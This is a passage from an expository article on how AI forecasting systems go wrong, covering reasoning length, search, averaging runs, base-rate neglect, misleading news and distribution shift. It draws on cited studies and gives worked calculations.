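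Two of these three comparisons are between different models, which may differ in more than reasoning length. But Guan and colleagues also interrupted long reasoning at set points and asked for the answer so far. With more rounds of reflection, the models found more solutions and became less confident.

### When thinking produces evidence

The disagreement most likely arises because the tasks differ in whether a model can check its own ideas. It can test a timetable against the rules, and each new valid timetable it finds proves that its earlier list was incomplete. Longer reasoning on this task therefore produces evidence, including evidence against the model's initial confidence. A model can also check some steps of a science problem, but it has nothing to check its answer against when it tries to remember an obscure fact or guess which label a group of scientists chose. Forecasting is usually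 closer to these last two tasks, because a model can check its arithmetic but can't work out by reasoning alone whether a minister is about to resign.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, turn this idea into a theorem. They consider facts that a model cannot work out from anything else, such as a stranger's birthday. Mutual information, written I(X; Y), measures how much knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X. If a procedure only questions a fixed model and has no other source of information, then

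I(right answer; final answer) ≤ I(right answer; trained model)

The procedure can use one long chain of reasoning or a thousand separate runs. Either way, its final answer cannot contain more information about the right answer than training put into the model. If there are m equally likely answers and the model has information I about which is right, the chance of error is at least

1 − (I + ln 2) / ln m

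For a birthday that never appeared in the training data, I is 0 and m is 365, so the model will be wrong at least 88% of the time. (The true figure is over 99%, because the bound is loose.)

The theorem limits accuracy but does not determine how confidence changes. Under the theorem, reasoning can still make better use of information a model already has. This matters for forecasting because a model may have learned both how often a government has fallen and who is in the current coalition without having connected the two.

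Search removes the limit because it brings in new information. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on questions whose answers are hard to find. With a search tool, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and lowered its share of wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%, with the remaining questions left unanswered. Without the tool, nearly twenty times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

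How much search helps depends on whether the answer can be found. Search raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the climate labels from 45.0% to 88.3%, probably because the reports are online and the model could look up the labels. Hobor and colleagues deliberately chose statistics that no published source gives in that form. In a small trial with 25 questions from each of four data sets, search raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's typical error by 140% and Gemini 3 Pro's by 77%. Related but different numbers may have misled the models. A model making a forecast is usually in a similar position, because it can find plenty about the event but not its outcome.

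### How a chain of reasoning supports its first guess

Once a language model has written a tentative answer, that answer influences every word that follows. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, was asked when an association of AI researchers had honored someone. At low effort, the model considered a few possibilities and declined to answer. At high effort, it wrote "maybe in 2005", mentioned the person's CV and a list on the association's website, and concluded that it was "fairly sure" of 2005. The year was wrong, and the model had no access to either document.

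Zhao and colleagues also measured where the final wrong answer first appeared in the reasoning. On SimpleQA, it appeared 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. High-effort reasoning was more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer came after roughly three times as many tokens, and their description of it as appearing earlier is true only relative to the length of the text. The bigger change was that the model wrote about twelve times as much after first mentioning the wrong answer, and often returned to it.

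This pattern fits confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for existing beliefs, but it doesn't prove that the invented support caused the confidence. The model may have leaned towards 2005 from the start and only written out its reasons later.

More reasoning also changes how often models answer. With more reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b's share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined. Grok-3 mini's share of wrong answers fell by 4.4 percentage points, mostly because it declined more often. An AI forecaster usually can't decline, because it has to give a number for every question. If it reasoned as gpt-oss-20b did, it might raise a forecast from 60% to 90% without finding any new evidence.

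A second model call can sometimes find the flaw. Mei and colleagues gave the reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and had it estimate the probability that the answer was right. When they prompted it to look for flaws, calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA. A neutral prompt slightly worsened calibration on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident after the review, and nearly twice as many of its confidence ratings fell between 90% and 95%. The reviewer has the same training as the model it reviews, so it may accept the same false reasons. In Metaculus' spring survey, bots that criticized their own forecasts did about as well as those that did not (r = −0.07).

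### Why averaging has a floor

Averaging runs reduces only the part of their error that differs between them. Suppose each forecast's error is b + d. The bias b is the average error on questions of this kind and is the same in every run. The remainder d has mean zero and variance s², and r is the correlation between the remainders of any two runs.

Averaging n forecasts leaves b unchanged. To find the variance of the average, add up the variances of the n remainders, each s², and the covariances of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs, each rs², and divide by n²:

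variance of the average = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

As n grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero, but r does not change. The table shows how much of a single run's variance remains.

| Number of runs | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 65% | 80% | 95% |
| 5 | 20% | 44% | 68% | 92% |
| 10 | 10% | 37% | 64% | 91% |
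| 1,000 | 0.1% | 30% | 60% | 90% |

If the errors of different runs have a correlation of 0.6, averaging ten runs leaves 64% of a single run's error variance, and averaging a thousand leaves 60%. Even averaging infinitely many such runs reduces the variance only as much as averaging about 1.7 independent runs would (1/0.6).

The bias comes on top of this. The total squared error is

b² + s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

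If the bias is 0.10, s is 0.20 and r is 0.6, a single run has an average squared error of 0.05. Averaging ten runs reduces it to 0.0356, and averaging a thousand reduces it to 0.0340. The bias contributes 0.01 in every case. A shared bias can be large. On the health questions that Hobor and colleagues asked, the true percentages had a median of 40.3%, but the models' estimates had a median of 18.0%. Averaging more such estimates would give a more stable number, but it would still be far too low.

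In the Bridgewater system, averaging ten runs improved the Brier score by 0.004. According to the formula, ten runs achieve 90% of the improvement that infinitely many would, so unlimited runs would lower the score by only about another 0.0004. The formula also predicts that the first five runs give 89% of the benefit of ten, which fits the developers' finding that most of the benefit came from the first five.

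A developer can observe how much the runs disagree, which depends on s²(1 − r), but that disagreement does not include the error the runs share. If ten runs all answer between 88% and 92%, they may have converged on the truth or all relied on the same misleading article, so their agreement is good evidence only if they had a real chance to disagree.

In many systems, the runs have little chance to make different errors. In mid-2025, Metaculus's own bots made a single internet search, then ran the same prompt five times on the results and combined the answers. If the search missed the decisive article, all five forecasts were made without it. The Bridgewater agents each search separately, which should make their errors less correlated, but they still use the same model.

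Using different models can help even if one of them is less accurate. Suppose one model's forecasts have an error variance of 0.04. Averaging two of its runs, whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, lowers the variance to 0.032. If a second model has an error variance of 0.05 but its errors have a correlation of only 0.3 with the first model's, averaging one forecast from each gives 0.029. The developer of one leading bot added xAI's Grok for this reason. The idea is plausible but not yet proven, since bots that combined several models did no better in the spring survey (r = −0.10).

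Telling the same model to play different characters seems to help less. One prize winner called it a mistake, and an unpublished Metaculus experiment with 30 questions found little or no benefit. A new character changes how the model approaches the question but adds no knowledge.

Bots built by separate developers may make similar errors if they rely on the same model. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the ten best bots in the survey, excluding Metaculus' own, all used recent GPT-5 models for their final forecasts, and nine of them used GPT-5.4. Combining these bots would average over different prompts and searches, but any bias in GPT-5.4 would mostly remain.

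Repeated runs help more when their results can be combined without averaging. Guan and colleagues ran a small Qwen model 32 times on each timetable problem and collected all the solutions. The share of correct solutions found rose from 10% to 50%, because one run could find solutions that another had missed. But the average gap between confidence and the share found fell only from 77 points to 64.

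### Wrong units, wrong dates and questions already "resolved"

Some of the largest scoring losses come from basic processing mistakes rather than poor judgment. The developer of nostreambot, one of the best open-source bots, traced a loss of 80 points on one question to a bug in how the program handled units. Other developers found that their bots had confused dates, or had treated open questions as already resolved and given near-certain forecasts.

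Repeated runs reduce the effect of such an error only if some of them avoid it. Suppose nine runs give an event a 30% chance, and a tenth misreads an old article and gives 99%. The average is 37%, and the median is still 30%. But if all ten runs receive the misleading article, all ten may give 99%. A units bug in the code that processes the final forecast affects the result no matter how many runs came before it.

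A near-certain forecast based on a misreading can be very costly under Metaculus' logarithmic scoring. If a bot gives 99% to an event that its rivals put at 50%, and the event does not happen, it loses

100 × ln(0.50 / 0.01) = 391 points

relative to them. In fall 2025, the five best bots with added software beat a plain version of the same model by 5 to 11 points per question, so a bot with that advantage would need 36 to 78 questions to make up for the error. Many developers therefore cap their forecasts to keep them away from 0 and 1, which limits the loss but leaves the misreading in place.

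Developers have to find and fix the misreading itself. In *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers*, one developer advises reviewing each forecast and fixing any systematic problem that causes a catastrophic miss. About two thirds of the fall winners reviewed their bots' output by hand, and several found unit and date errors that way. In spring, developers who did a lot of manual review scored no better than the others (r = 0.00). But developers whose bots keep failing have the most reason to review, so this result doesn't show that reviewing is useless.

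## How AI forecasters misjudge base rates and news

Even a system that gets every date and unit right has to combine how often similar events happen with what the news suggests about this one. It can overreact to a dramatic report, raising its forecast far above what such reports have justified in the past. It can also keep its forecast too low by relying on a low historical frequency after the situation has changed.

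### What a rumour is worth

Suppose 5% of companies of a certain kind receive a takeover bid in a given year. A rumour precedes 80% of the bids, but rumours also circulate about 20% of the companies that never receive one. If there is now a rumour about one company, how likely is a bid?

Of 1,000 such companies, 50 will receive a bid and 950 will not. Rumours circulate about 40 of the 50 and 190 of the 950. That makes 230 companies with a rumour, of which 40 receive a bid, or about 17%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

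P(bid, given a rumour) = (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.174

A forecaster who ignores the base rate will say 80% instead of 17.4%. They might confuse the share of bids that follow a rumour with the share of rumours that lead to a bid, or treat a bid and no bid as equally likely before the rumour. Either mistake adds (0.80 − 0.174)² = 0.39 to the expected Brier score. Staying at 5% because they never heard the rumour would add only 0.015, so in this example ignoring the news is a much smaller error than ignoring the base rate.

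The rule is easier to use with odds:

odds after the news = odds before the news × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often this news appears before events than before non-events, here 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. It raises the odds from 1:19 to 4:19. A second, independent rumour of the same quality would raise them to 16:19, or 46%, but an article that repeats the first rumour has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. A system that mistook five copies of one rumour for five independent rumours would multiply the original odds by 4 five times and forecast 98%.

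### Which cases to compare with

The 5% in the example depends on the comparison class, the group of past cases that the forecaster considers similar. If the company is a drug developer that has just finished a successful trial, the forecaster could start from the yearly bid rate for all listed companies (perhaps 1%), for drug developers (perhaps 5%), or for drug developers with a successful trial (perhaps 20%). If the rumour is equally informative in each class, these rates lead to very different forecasts.

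| Base rate | Forecast after the rumour |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% |

The narrowest class contains the fewest cases, so its base rate is harder to estimate. If only eight past companies fit the description and two received bids, the observed rate is 25%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 65%. The rumour may also be less informative in a narrow class. Reporters may speculate about almost every company with a successful trial, so that rumours appear in 90% of the cases that end in a bid and 60% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.5, and the rumour raises the probability of a bid from 20% to 27% instead of to 50%.

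A forecaster can also easily count the same evidence twice. If the comparison class is "companies that newspapers have named as takeover targets", its base rate already reflects the rumour, so using Bayes' rule to update on the rumour again would make the forecast too high.

### Puzzles that supply the base rate

A textbook puzzle gives all the numbers, so the solver only has to do the arithmetic. Models that can prove open conjectures can surely do this arithmetic, and in OptimismBench they all repeated a probability that the text stated. But a puzzle can also contain a cue that may lead people to neglect the numbers.

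*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave three older models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, pairs of decision scenarios, one with such a cue and one without. The cue shifted the average answer by 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale. These figures combine neglect of base rates with three other errors, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number, so they don't separately measure how well the models use base rates. Prompts meant to remove the bias lowered accuracy on these tasks by 4.4%, where accuracy means giving the same answer as without the cue.

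An AI forecaster has to work out the base rate itself, by choosing a comparison class and finding out how often the event happened in it. It also has to estimate how often similar news appeared and the event didn't follow. That number is probably the hardest to find, because a newspaper that prints a takeover rumour rarely reports a year later that no bid was made. A model can therefore apply Bayes' rule correctly and still make a bad forecast because its estimates were wrong.

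### Ten snippets of news

In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) tested how news affects forecasts. They collected about 10,000 questions from the forecasting sites Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold, covering January to July 2025. After removing thinly traded questions and trivial ones, such as daily coin flips, they had 392 left. They drew 150 of these, 25 from each of six categories.

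Four models, GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered every question twice, first with only the question and its creation date, then with up to ten news snippets from a search engine as well. The models could not search for themselves, and Karkar and Chopra removed any snippets newer than the question. They prompted the models to give reasons for and against, state an initial probability, and check for overconfidence.

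The table averages the published accuracies of the four models.

| Category | Right without news | Right with news | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% | +12 |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | +7 |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | +1 |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | −5 |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | −10 |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | −14 |
| All | 63.7% | 62.2% | −1.5 |

News helped in finance and sports, hurt in entertainment and technology, and made little difference overall.

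GPT-5, the most capable of the four models, did at least as well with news as without it in every category, and its total rose from 94 right answers to 99. The average losses in entertainment and technology came entirely from the other three models. Perhaps better models are less easily misled by a poor selection of news, but a gain of five questions is too small to establish that.

The results for single categories are also weak evidence. With 25 questions per category, each answer is worth 4 percentage points, and luck can easily move a model's accuracy by 19 points in either direction. Comparing the same questions with and without news removes only some of this noise. The two largest of the 24 changes, DeepSeek-R1's fall from 68% to 40% in entertainment and GPT-4.1's rise from 40% to 68% in finance, each amount to a net seven questions. All four models are also old by now.

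Accuracy ignores confidence, so the Brier scores should be more informative, but some of them cannot be right. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly and yet has a listed Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities agreed with its answers, each right answer would add at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so the score could not exceed

0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34

The likely cause is the same confusion as in KalshiBench, where a confident and correct "no" could count as a confident "yes".

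A larger test with newer models is more favorable to news. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, had 12 models forecast 230 Polymarket events from March to May 2026, each at several dates during the event's life. With tools, a model could search 18.8 million dated news articles, read them in full and run calculations. The tools improved the Brier score of all 12 models. GPT-5.5's went from 0.698 to 0.564, and the share of events on which its favorite outcome was the right one rose from 44% to 58%. (Most of the events have more than two possible outcomes, and the score adds up the squared errors for all of them, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is not comparable with the yes-or-no scores above.)

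The two studies differ in more than the age of the models. The agents in Forecast-Dojo could follow up a doubtful report with another search, while Karkar and Chopra's models had only ten snippets. Ye and colleagues also kept only events for which their archive contained enough evidence for an informed forecast, which makes searching more likely to help. Their study is also a backtest, so a misdated article could have revealed an outcome, although they screened for this.

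### A tariff, a stock index and an acronym

Karkar and Chopra give three examples of questions on which news made the forecast worse. They chose the examples for that reason, so they show how news can mislead a model but not how often it does. The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio implied by each change in forecast. This ratio is the odds with news divided by the odds without it.

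| Question | Chance of "yes" without news | With news | Outcome | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tariffs on China above 150% by the end of June 2025? | 12% | 42% | no | 5.3 |
| S&P 500 above 6,050 on 13 June 2025? | 34% | 54% | no | 2.3 |
| Will MATS applications open in March? | 58% | 35% | yes | 0.4 |

Karkar and Chopra present the tariff question as a case of a model giving too much weight to rumour. They write that headlines from late April and May called a rise to 150% "likely", and that the model switched from "no" to "yes" after reading them. But the full reasoning in their appendix shows that the answer stayed at "no", while the probability of "yes" rose from 12% to 42%.

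On 11 April, without news, the model reasoned that large tariff increases take time and invite retaliation, and that a broad tariff above 150% was extremely rare in peacetime. The model then received snippets of news that the United States had just raised its tariffs on China, to as much as 145% by some reports. It concluded that the government was willing to act fast but might pause after such large increases.

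Raising the forecast from 12% to 42% would be justified only if this news were about five times as likely when tariffs were going to pass 150% as when they were not. That may be too much, since a government that has just raised tariffs to 145% has less reason to go further. But the reports were highly relevant. They mostly described increases that had already happened, and the model that gave 12% did not know how high tariffs already were. The 12% forecast scored better because tariffs did not pass 150%, but that doesn't prove it was more reasonable.

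Their example of recency bias, which means giving the latest news too much weight compared with the longer record, is the question of whether the stock index would pass 6,050 two days later. Without news, the model did not know where the index stood, so it estimated the chance from several possible levels: about 10% if the index was at 5,800, 25–40% if it was just under 6,000, and 50–65% if it was at 6,000 or more. It settled on 34%. When given news that the index had returned to 6,000 for the first time since February and that strategists had raised their year-end targets, it raised its forecast to 54%.

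Some of this change is recency bias. The model counted the strategists' optimism as a reason to expect a rise within two days, although a year-end target is almost no evidence about such a short period. But most of the change follows from the model's earlier estimates, which were already at least 50% for an index at 6,000.

The model's base rates were probably the real mistake. In the version with news, it gave a "base rate" of 45–55% for an index near 6,000 rising another 0.8% within two days. If daily changes average about zero and have a standard deviation of 1%, the two-day standard deviation is about 1.4%, and such a rise happens only about 28% of the time. The model had no price data to count from, so it made up a base rate and used that. Karkar and Chopra call the resulting 54% forecast overconfident, but that word is too strong, since a 54% forecast should fail almost half the time.

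In the third question, MATS is an academic program. Without news, the model recalled that the program usually opened applications around March and forecast 58%. When it was given news, the search engine returned snippets about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same abbreviation. The model then reasoned that large trade shows open applications months in advance and that this one takes place in late March, so applications would already be open by then. It ended at 35%. Karkar and Chopra call this change in the question's meaning "definition drift".

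This was also an error in the comparison class, because the model reasoned soundly about trade shows but the question was not about one. Its reasoning included the possibility that "MATS" meant something else, which raised its forecast from 30% to 35%. Equal weight on the two meanings would have given a forecast of 44%, the average of 58% and 30%. The word "applications" fits an academic program better than a trucking show, so the forecast should have been higher still.

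### Counting cases and asking for them

The obvious remedy is to make the system work out a base rate before it reads the news, and there is some evidence from competition that this helps. Among the 29 prize winners in grace_mclain's fall 2025 survey, explicitly calculating base rates correlated with the score (r = 0.38, p = 0.032). Metaculus adds that 40% of the top 15 winners (about six bots) did this, compared with 7% of the bottom half (about one bot).

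The link did not reappear in spring 2026, when Metaculus found a correlation of 0.02 between using explicit base rates and score across 41 bots (p = 0.907). The spring figure includes bots that won nothing and uses the average score per question instead of the total, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier one. Both samples are also small enough that either result is compatible with a modest benefit. Some developers may have computed base rates badly, and the survey can't distinguish them from those who did it well.

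Looking up similar questions that have already resolved, a related habit, has done better. In fall, 34% of the winners had their bots do this and none of the non-winners did (p = 0.04), although it made little difference among the winners. In spring, checking similar questions or prediction markets had a correlation of 0.34 with the score, the second highest of the 33 features, but it was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Similar resolved questions give a bot a comparison class, whereas an open market gives it a crowd's current forecast, which it can copy. The spring survey combined the two, so its result may have little to do with base rates.

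Telling a model to think about base rates is easier than having it count cases, but it achieves less. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability, using 100 ForecastBench questions from December 2024 and four models from 2024, none of which could search. One prompt asked how often similar events had happened and told the model to adjust from there. Another asked in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur.

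| Prompt | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| How many of 100 similar cases? | −0.014 |
| Base rate first | −0.011 |
| Several comparison classes | −0.004 |
| Warning about overconfidence | 0.000 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |

The first two gains were not significant in the main analysis, only in a simpler one that treats all the forecasts as independent even though every model answered the same 100 questions. Combining the two prompts gave a gain of only 0.004. A second study added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, and none of its combined prompts was reliably better than the plain request.

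The prompt for Bayesian reasoning clearly did harm. It moved forecasts an average of 19.9 points from 50%, the most of any prompt, compared with 13.4 for the plain request, and the bolder forecasts were less accurate. This is probably because Bayes' rule needs a base rate and a likelihood ratio, and a model without search has to guess both. If it guesses a ratio of 4 for each of three weak clues, it multiplies the odds by 64. Metaculus reports that prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles also did badly in its experiments, though the samples were small.

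Using a program to write forecasting prompts has had mixed results. In Metaculus' *Analysis of Automated Prompt Engineering for Forecasting*, an optimizer that searched for better prompts clearly improved GPT-4.1-nano, moderately improved GPT-4.1 and did not improve DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4.1's gain did not carry over to the live contest of fall 2025, where the optimized prompt averaged 2.76 points per question and the original averaged 4.71. The optimizer had rewarded prompts for matching the crowd's forecasts rather than actual outcomes, which may explain the difference.

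These studies don't show whether an accurate count of past cases would help a current model that can search. The prompts tested only what older models could recall, and the surveys recorded only what developers said they did. A direct test would give one model the same questions with and without a base rate computed from data.

### Holding on to a base rate too long

Some news justifies a large move away from the base rate. Keeping all of a system's forecasts close to the base rate, as a developer may be tempted to do after seeing it fall for rumours, can therefore cause errors too. Suppose a filing shows that a competitor has bought 9% of the company's shares. Suppose also that such filings appear in 30% of cases where a bid follows but only 0.5% of cases where none does. The likelihood ratio is 60, which raises the probability of a bid from the 5% base rate to 76%. A system that moves only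 to 10% has an expected Brier score 0.43 higher than if it had said 76%. That increase is slightly larger than the one for the forecaster who believed the rumour and said 80%.

Neglecting the base rate does much less damage when the evidence is this strong. A system that started from even odds would forecast 98% after the filing instead of 76%, which adds only 0.05. The base rate matters most when the news is weak, so a system has to judge how strong the news is to decide how closely to stay to the base rate.

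Some of the misses that Schwarz's auditors examined look like this opposite error. They include the low forecasts for a UN ceasefire resolution and for talks between the United States and Venezuela, both unusual by historical standards. The tariff forecast made without news had the same weakness, because it relied on how rare such tariffs had been before April 2025, but the outcome happened to favor it. A base rate can also stop applying when the world changes.

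Forecast-Dojo offers a rough measure of how well models keep up with events. Between the first and last third of an event's life, the average Brier score of the models with search improved from 0.670 to 0.606. The market's score improved about two and a half times as much, from 0.597 to 0.438. The models may therefore be underusing new information, but traders can also draw on sources outside the news archive. Ye and colleagues found that models which recorded more new evidence in their notes tended to improve more (a correlation of 0.74 across the 12 models), while the number of searches was less closely correlated with improvement (0.31). This suggests that part of the problem is that models fail to notice relevant news in the first place.

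The same study ran each model with a notebook that kept its previous assessment from one date to the next, and again with the model starting afresh each time. If the models tended to stick to their earlier forecasts, the notebook should have slowed their improvement. Their average score improved from 0.671 to 0.612 with the notebook, almost as much as without it.

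## What happens when the world changes after training

A model learns its base rates and rules of thumb from the period its training data cover. It keeps using them after the world changes, often without becoming less confident. Searching for recent news supplies facts the model lacks, but may not correct its assumptions about what those facts imply.

### Unfamiliar inputs, changed frequencies and changed relations

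Let x be the signs a forecaster sees, such as a takeover rumour, and y the outcome, such as a bid. P(x) is how often the signs occur, and P(y|x) is the probability of the outcome given those signs. A model learns an estimate of P(y|x) in training, and distribution shift can make that estimate wrong in three ways.

The distribution of inputs, P(x), may change while the relationship between inputs and outcomes, P(y|x), stays the same. For example, a model trained mostly on takeovers of American companies might have to forecast bids for Vietnamese ones. Even if takeover rumours are equally reliable in both countries, the model may misread the Vietnamese cases because it has seen few of them.

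The outcome may become more or less frequent while the signs that go with it stay the same. In the earlier takeover example, 5% of companies received a bid, and rumours circulated about 80% of those companies and 20% of the others. If cheap credit doubles the share of companies that receive a bid, rumours are still four times as common among those companies as among the others, but the probability of a bid after a rumour rises from 17% to 31%. This changes P(y|x), but anyone who notices the new bid rate can correct for it with Bayes' rule. A developer can also cause this problem by training on a short period. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that questions from a short period carry that period's biases, so a model trained during a merger boom might keep expecting too many bids after the boom ends.

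Finally, the relation between signs and outcome may change. Suppose a new law silences people who know about a coming bid, while idle speculation about other companies grows. Rumours now precede only 20% of bids, and 23% of the other companies attract rumours too. The table shows what happens to 1,000 companies in each case.

| | Before | Bids become more frequent | Rumours change their meaning |
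|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with a bid | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Companies with a rumour | 230 | 260 | 230 |
| Companies with both | 40 | 80 | 10 |
| P(bid, given a rumour) | 17% | 31% | 4% |

A changed relation is the hardest of these shifts to notice. In the last column, there are as many rumours and bids as before, and each article reads just like the old ones, so a model has no reason to lower its confidence. The change shows up only when forecasts are compared with outcomes, which takes time. If bids still followed 17% of rumours, 16 rumours in a row would come to nothing about 5% of the time, so a forecaster needs roughly that many failures before doubting the old figure. Even at the new rate of 4%, at least one of 16 rumours would lead to a bid about half the time, interrupting the run.

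### Confidence far from the data

Models often don't become less confident when inputs are unfamiliar, even though such inputs should be easier to handle because a model could recognize them. Two studies of neural networks that sort inputs into classes, both from before language models became serious forecasters, show why.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of network becomes almost certain far from anything it has seen. These networks consist of units that let positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero (called ReLUs). Together, the units divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the score for every class is a linear function of the input. Because the number of regions is finite, an input that keeps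 moving away in one direction eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the two highest scores grows in proportion to the distance. With two classes, the network turns this gap into a probability by the formula

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

Suppose a network forecasts recessions from one economic indicator. Its training data contain values only up to 4, and from 4 upward the gap between its logits for "recession" and "no recession" is half the indicator's value. The network gives a recession an 88% chance when the indicator is at 4, 99.3% at 10 and over 99.9999% at 40. The last two forecasts may happen to be right, but they are nearly certain only because the network extends a straight line beyond its training data.

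The theorem holds for almost every direction, as long as no two classes have the same slope within a region. It does not hold for some models, such as radial basis function networks. Their scores depend on how close an input is to the training examples, so the scores fade to zero with distance and every class ends up about equally likely. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding an extra class that becomes the most likely one far from the training data.

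The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues point out that pixel brightness has a limit. A language model's inputs are limited too, since its words come from a fixed vocabulary. The proof therefore doesn't apply directly to AI forecasters, but it shows that a network can be highly confident without any evidence.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained networks on ordinary photographs, then tested their accuracy and confidence on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths. A blurred dog is still a dog, so distortion changes P(x), the distribution of inputs, but not the right answer. Confidence did not fall as fast as accuracy, so calibration got worse as the distortion grew. Rescaling the confidence to fit undistorted photographs worked well on other undistorted photographs,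 but much less well on heavily distorted ones. Using past outcomes to correct forecasts may likewise work less well once conditions change. In a separate test, networks trained on handwritten digits were mostly very confident about pictures that contained no digits.

Averaging ten separately trained networks performed best under heavy distortion, and five gave most of the benefit. Running one language model repeatedly is not equivalent, since each run uses the same trained network. Language models may still do better, as *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a finding that larger models and more training data tend to improve calibration on shifted inputs.

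### Local facts and outdated facts

In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) tested how current language models judge their own knowledge of unfamiliar subjects. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 received trivia questions in English and the same questions in Marathi, a language of western India. They also received 201 questions that native speakers had written about local events in Marathi news from before the models' training cutoffs. Before answering, each model estimated its chance of getting the question right. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of these estimates.

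| Model | English trivia | Same trivia in Marathi | Local Marathi events |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.421 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.378 |

Changing the language did much less harm than changing the subject. When a model got one local question right and another wrong, its estimates also ranked the two correctly only 52% and 56% of the time, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Estimates made after answering were better calibrated, with expected calibration errors of 0.287 and 0.255, perhaps because trying to answer reveals some of what the model doesn't know.

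Kale warns that the local questions differ from the trivia in other ways too. They were probably harder, and Michael and colleagues found that models are generally more overconfident on hard questions. Kale also had two people sort 200 wrong answers from all the tests by cause. Confidence was highest when the model had invented facts, averaging 84% before answering and 76% afterwards, and lower when the model plainly lacked the information. *CALIBER* (2026) reports that training a model specifically to state its confidence before and after reasoning improves its calibration on unfamiliar kinds of questions, but that the calibration is still not good.

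Outdated facts are the simplest case of a changed relation, since the right answer to the same question changes. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) studied 1,342 facts about who governs, coaches, chairs or owns something. They asked six small open models, with cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024, for the right name in a given year. When asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, for example, Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel instead of Luis Enrique.

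The models' uncertainty gave little warning of these errors. Elbadry and colleagues tested several measures of uncertainty, such as how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. In pairs of one fact that had changed since training and one that had not, the measures identified the changed fact 49% to 57% of the time. A filter for unusually uncertain answers missed 55% of the outdated ones, and 31% of the outdated answers were more confident than the typical correct answer. Outdated answers were still less certain than correct ones on average, so the paper's claim that such methods are blind to change by construction is slightly too strong.

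A simple classifier that read the models' internal states picked out the changed fact 83% to 95% of the time. The changes happened after training, so the models had no information about them and the classifier must rely on another signal. Elbadry and colleagues think it detects how strongly other names competed with the answer during recall. When they removed this signal from Llama 2, none of the 300 answers they checked changed, so the model does not seem to use it when answering.

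These models are small and old, and the questions were about facts rather than future events. But the same problem could easily affect forecasts. If a model's confidence depends on how firmly training established a pattern, it will be especially confident in a long-standing pattern, even one that has just ended.

### How forecasts age

*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) was an early attempt to measure how forecasts get worse as a model's knowledge ages. Its benchmark, Daily Oracle, has over 31,000 questions that language models wrote from news articles published between January 2020 and December 2024. Eight models answered the questions without search. Two of them, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, had also helped produce the questions. Over the five calendar years, average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions (a relative fall of 21.55%) and from 58.3% to 51.7% on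 multiple-choice questions (a relative fall of 11.33%).

These figures reflect more than ageing. Four of the five models with known cutoffs were trained on data up to 2023 or 2024, which could include the answers to many of the earlier questions. The benchmark also counts refusals as errors. Mixtral 8x7B refused so often that it scored 36% on the 2024 true-or-false questions, where random guessing would get 50%.

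The yearly accuracies of individual models are more informative.

| Model and cutoff | Questions | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, September 2021 | True or false | 62.9% | 60.1% | 59.4% | 57.1% | 56.1% |
| | Multiple choice | 50.3% | 50.4% | 44.4% | 41.5% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4, April 2023 | True or false | 69.7% | 66.4% | 60.4% | 60.5% | 56.9% |
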